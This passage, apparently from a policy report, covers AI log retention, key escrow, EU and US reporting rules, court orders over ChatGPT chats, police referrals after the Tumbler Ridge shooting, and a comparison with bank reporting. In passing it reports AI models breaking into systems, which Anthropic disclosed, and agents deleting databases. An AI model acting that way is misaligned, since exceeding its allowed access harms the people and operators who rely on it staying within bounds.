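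In reply to *Keys Under Doormats*, He and colleagues argue that two agencies are a less concentrated target than one. They are right that a thief would have to break into both, but each database still covers everyone. They concede that a cryptographic threshold would resist abuse better. They also propose that nobody should deploy escrow where courts can't restrain the authority that uses it, but they decline to judge whether China's courts can, which is the most important question about the system.

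Investigators need logs to explain why an agent did something such as deleting a database, and several proposals would make those logs more useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies include redacted logs in incident reports and be ready to share fuller ones with investigators. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) would store fingerprints of an agent's records outside the company, so that investigators could detect later edits. The *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) derives a separate key for each event from a key that covers a longer period. The owner can then disclose a few events and keep the rest secret, or erase a whole period by destroying its key. The recorder's tests used mostly artificial workloads and simulated failures.

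None of these gives an outsider a share of the key. As far as is publicly known, no AI provider escrows the keys to its customers' logs.

The techniques needed for such a scheme exist, however. A provider could encrypt each customer's log under a new key every day and split the key among the customer, itself and an independent investigator, so that any two of them could reconstruct it. The provider couldn't read old logs alone. If the customer turned out to be a front for criminals, the provider and the investigator could open the logs without the customer's consent, which they couldn't do if only the customer held the keys. With 10,000 customers and 30 days of logs, there would be 300,000 keys, and an investigation into three days of one customer's logs would use three of them.

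In this design a judge's approval would be only a rule that the holders promise to follow, as it is in the Chinese system. A designer could make it a technical requirement by using both methods of splitting. Exclusive-or would divide each daily key into a court's share and a remainder, and the 2-of-3 method would then divide the remainder among the other holders. No combination of those holders could open anything without the court, though a judge who approved every request would provide no protection. Courts would also have to guard a large number of secrets, and a court that lost them would make the logs permanently unreadable.

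Splitting keys suits this purpose better than it suits wiretaps, because investigations after an incident are less urgent. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models about three months after the earliest one, so waiting a few days for signatures would have made little difference. But stopping an attack in progress still depends on automatic alerts.

Escrow would also reach only people who use a provider that keeps logs, so it would not cover local models or services with zero data retention. The key shares would be as attractive to thieves as Clipper's, unless the holders kept them offline. A legislature could later widen the conditions for release from serious AI incidents to ordinary crime without changing the technology.

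For these reasons, log escrow makes most sense for agents that act for businesses. Their logs mostly concern company operations, a provider can write the release conditions into a contract, and firms that share a task may want a neutral way to settle who caused an accident. It makes least sense for personal chats, where the records are far more intimate and the users have no say in the conditions.

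## Courts, police and reporting duties

Laws, courts and police partly control what happens to the logs a provider keeps, whether or not it escrows the keys. Some laws require companies to keep records, others require them to delete personal data, and courts and police can order them to hand over the data they hold. One company can face all three demands at once. For several months in 2025, a New York court made OpenAI store chats that users had deleted, although EU law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it.

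### Duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. They don't cover an ordinary chat with a general-purpose assistant. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates in the table come from Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The other three sets of rules concern incidents.

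| Rule | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for safety components in products |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and keep the documentation for five years | August 2025 |
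| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

None of these rules forbids zero data retention (ZDR) or confidential inference. A recruitment firm that ranks applicants using a model rented under ZDR would have to log events such as when the system ran and whom it scored. The model's supplier would not have to store the prompts, because the AI Act requires each organisation to keep only the logs under its own control. The Act also leaves the log's contents mostly open, setting a minimum list only for systems that use faces or other biometrics to identify people at a distance. With confidential inference, the sealed software could encrypt the log and send it to the firm.

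Incident-reporting rules are easier for a developer to satisfy if it doesn't look for incidents. It can report only what it discovers, and California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery. Anthropic could disclose its models' three break-ins in July 2026 only because it had kept the transcripts. A provider that can't see the activity on its own servers may therefore file fewer reports than a rival with the same number of accidents, and a regulator comparing the two could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safer.

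### Duties to delete them

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation). The company must delete or anonymise the data once that purpose no longer requires it (storage limitation). The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period, so a provider that stores prompts for 30 days has to justify that choice.

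Security is a legitimate purpose under the GDPR, but the company must also show that the storage is necessary and doesn't override the interests of the people concerned. The best evidence would come from past attacks. Suppose a provider reviews 100 confirmed attacks and finds that it could have detected 60 of them with seven days of history, 88 with 30 days and 90 with 90 days. Keeping 30 days instead of seven would catch 28 more attacks, which is a decent argument for a month. Extending that to 90 days would catch only two more and triple the amount of innocent people's text in storage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures like these, though the ShinyHunters case helps Anthropic a little, since it spanned three weeks and a seven-day log would have lost the first two.

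Someone challenging the 30-day period could argue that a provider might keep scores instead of text, or keep text from only some accounts. They could also cite a 2023 case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected the three-year period for which Schufa, a German credit agency, kept records of discharged insolvencies. The public register deleted those records after six months. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged text looks more vulnerable to such a challenge than the 30-day period, at least where a reviewer has already found the flag to be a false alarm.

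A government that ordered every provider to keep everyone's prompts would have a harder time defending the order in court. In 2014 the same court struck down an EU law that made telecom companies store records of who contacted whom for six months to two years, even though the records didn't include the content of messages. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but that member states postponed a vote on them in June 2026 because they disagreed about what to change.

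Some users are also bound by professional secrecy. In Germany, it can be a crime for lawyers or doctors to reveal the secrets of their clients or patients. They may use outside technology companies, but only as far as their work requires and only if they bind the company to secrecy. That exception doesn't easily cover a provider whose staff may read flagged text for the provider's own safety purposes, which is one reason law firms pressed for ZDR.

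### The New York Times order

The *New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and argued that people who used it to get round a paywall might delete their chats. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". A district judge upheld the order in June.

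The preservation order covered consumer ChatGPT, including chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI's abuse monitoring log for ordinary API traffic. OpenAI kept that log for safety, but it had become evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles, so OpenAI could no longer delete entries after 30 days. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

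OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, except for some accounts linked to the news organisations, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld that order too in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. The users who wrote the rest weren't parties to the lawsuit, and removing names does little to protect someone who has described their divorce in detail.

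The order was unusual and lasted less than five months. But it shows that a provider can keep a promise to delete logs after a fixed time only if no court orders otherwise. Customers who need certainty have to make sure the provider never stores the text.

### Police requests

Governments also ask for chat records directly, and these requests are increasing quickly. OpenAI has published figures for late 2025 and, on its *Trust & transparency* page, for the first half of 2026.

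| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details without content | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. It disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests, in which police say somebody is in danger and ask for data without waiting for a court order.

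Police can start with a chat and look for the person who wrote it. In a case that became public in October 2025, a suspect had told an undercover US agent about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, and investigators used a warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed them. A provider can answer such a request only if it stores searchable text and can connect it to an account.

A chat can end up in court even if the provider deletes its copy. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that the *Washington Post* found a dozen cases over two years in which chatbot logs appeared in public court records, and that in many of them investigators had taken the logs from the user's own device. Zero retention and sealed servers would not have kept investigators from getting the logs that way, and neither would a local model if its software saved the conversation.

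### Whether chats are privileged

Clients can normally refuse to hand over confidential communications with their lawyers. US courts disagree about whether similar protection covers someone who discusses a case with a chatbot.

*What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in which a New York federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, who had been charged with securities fraud, to hand over notes on his defence that he had drafted with Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff also reasoned that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and disclose them to the authorities.

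The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT records of a woman representing herself in an employment case. The ruling concerned work product, the material a party prepares for a lawsuit. A party generally loses this protection only by showing the material to an opponent or making it easy for the opponent to get, and the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person. According to an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (Gil, 2026), a Texas court also found that privilege covered ChatGPT consultations in a commercial dispute.

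Rakoff's reasoning gives lawyers a practical incentive to prefer services that can't read prompts. If a privacy policy that permits disclosure weakens a claim to confidentiality, a contract for zero retention or an attested sealed server might strengthen it. Neither would have solved Heppner's other problem, which was that he hadn't been talking to a lawyer.

### Reports of child abuse material

AI companies initiate most of their disclosures themselves. A US provider that becomes aware of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The provider must then preserve the reported material for a year. Because of these duties, even zero data retention (ZDR) contracts make an exception for such images.

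OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with fewer than 15,000 from Anthropic. The totals are a poor measure of the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it counts later additions as separate reports.

The law requires providers to report what they find but not to search for it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, explains why this distinction matters in American courts. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If Congress forced companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and that the evidence was inadmissible. One appeals court upheld the present law because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

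A provider can therefore lawfully build a service whose contents it cannot see and never file a report. De Mello Barreto points to WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from finding material that it would report if it appeared on a public Facebook page. The same reasoning applies to sealed AI servers.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Threats of violence are harder to report than images because reviewers have to guess what somebody will do. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at a school before killing herself. About two dozen others were injured.

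OpenAI had seen warning signs eight months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that about a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to alert the police.

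The shooter then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after police released her name.

Thirty people who were at the school sued in September 2026, following suits by victims' families in April. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls the claim about the public relations chief "absolutely false" and denies that political or public relations factors played any part.

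British Columbia's government also sued, asserting that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible but hard to establish, since nobody knows what the police would have done with the information in June 2025.

By both sides' accounts, better visibility would not have changed the first decision, because OpenAI had the text and people had read it. OpenAI lacked a lower threshold for referral and a way to connect the second account to the first. The ban may have reduced what OpenAI could see, because the user learned from it that someone had noticed and she was free to start again elsewhere. This is a reason to decide whether to refer a user at the same time as deciding on a ban.

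OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers may now refer someone who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Even if only 500 million people use ChatGPT, that is one referral for every 2.5 million users. OpenAI didn't say how many referrals led to anything, or how many it made before it changed the rules. It plans to publish its first regular report on the subject in early 2027.

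Access to the shooter's chats remains in dispute. According to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI gave the second account to the police but refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October, OpenAI also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

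Meanwhile, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September over "strangers" at outside companies reviewing millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The plaintiffs could win both disputes, because OpenAI may have let too many people read ordinary chats and still acted too slowly on the worst ones.

### Should the law require threat reports?

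Canada's government responded in June 2026 with Bill C-34. The bill would require chatbot operators above a certain size to publish a safety plan with their criteria and procedures for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). They would also have to disclose how often they notify the police, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. They would have to keep records that show they complied. Fines could reach 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill was at second reading in July, and regulators would still have to settle much of the detail.

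These provisions require companies to explain when they call the police, but don't list threats that companies must report. Law professor Michael Geist had recommended a similar approach in March (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026). Emily Laidlaw, another law professor, told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026).

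Critics of a stricter reporting duty expect companies to protect themselves by reporting anything ambiguous. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also argues that providers lack context. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, whereas OpenAI had only the shooter's chats.

The point about context partly supports referral, though. The police had the background and OpenAI had records of the violent conversations, so a referral might have let one officer see both. That is a good reason to send the police a few serious cases with enough detail to check them, but not to let each company set its own threshold. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, complained to Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. Published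 criteria would help with that, provided someone outside the company can also check how it applies them.

### The comparison with banks

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must record who their customers are, report cash transactions above $10,000, and report suspected crimes. De Mello Barreto treats the Act as a possible model for AI.

The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974. The government still needed legal process to obtain the records, and the duties covered particular kinds of transaction with a clear connection to crime. De Mello Barreto suggests that an AI law could follow the same pattern by covering only catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Software would look for defined warning signs, and providers would not send unflagged chats to the government. They would delete records after a set time unless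 a warrant required them to keep them.

De Mello Barreto acknowledges that chats reveal more than bank statements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave mobile phone location records more protection than bank records, partly because location records reveal so much about a person's life. A court that applied the same reasoning to chatbots might reject a broad duty to store everyone's prompts.

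The Act's practical record is also discouraging. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them. In one year their systems raised about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. The banks spent about $2.4 billion and employed 14,000 people on this work. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 banks, roughly 25,600 reports led to follow-up, or one for every 625 alerts, and the banks spent around $94,000 for each.

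Those figures overstate the waste. The spending also paid for identity checks and cash reports, police can use a report without contacting the bank, and the banks wanted lighter rules. But a report that nobody follows up still puts a customer's name in a government database. For a chatbot user, the entry might describe their violent thoughts.

The incentives explain much of the volume. American banks can face penalties for failing to report, while the law protects them from being sued for reporting. Suppose that a report costs $500 to prepare and that missing a real case costs a company $1 million. It saves money by reporting whenever

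p × $1,000,000 > $500

where p is the chance that the suspicion is right. That means reporting any suspicion with more than one chance in 2,000 of being correct. An AI law with heavy fines for missed threats and none for careless reports would have the same effect. Paying for an independent review of a sample of reports, and penalising companies whose reports are consistently worthless, would raise the threshold.

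Banks are also prohibited from telling a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert goes to the customer first, so a similar secrecy rule for AI would require Anthropic to change the system, at least when the customer is the suspect.

The biggest difference is that a bank needs records to know how much money is in each account, while an AI provider can answer a question without keeping a record of it. De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report without a duty to monitor could encourage companies to stop looking, and several products now make that easy. A duty to keep records would remove that option, but it would also create a store of intimate text that the next copyright plaintiff could ask a judge for. De Mello Barreto proposes barring the police from using the records for anything except preventing catastrophic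 harm. The bar would have to cover civil lawsuits too, since newspapers, not police, obtained the 20 million chats.
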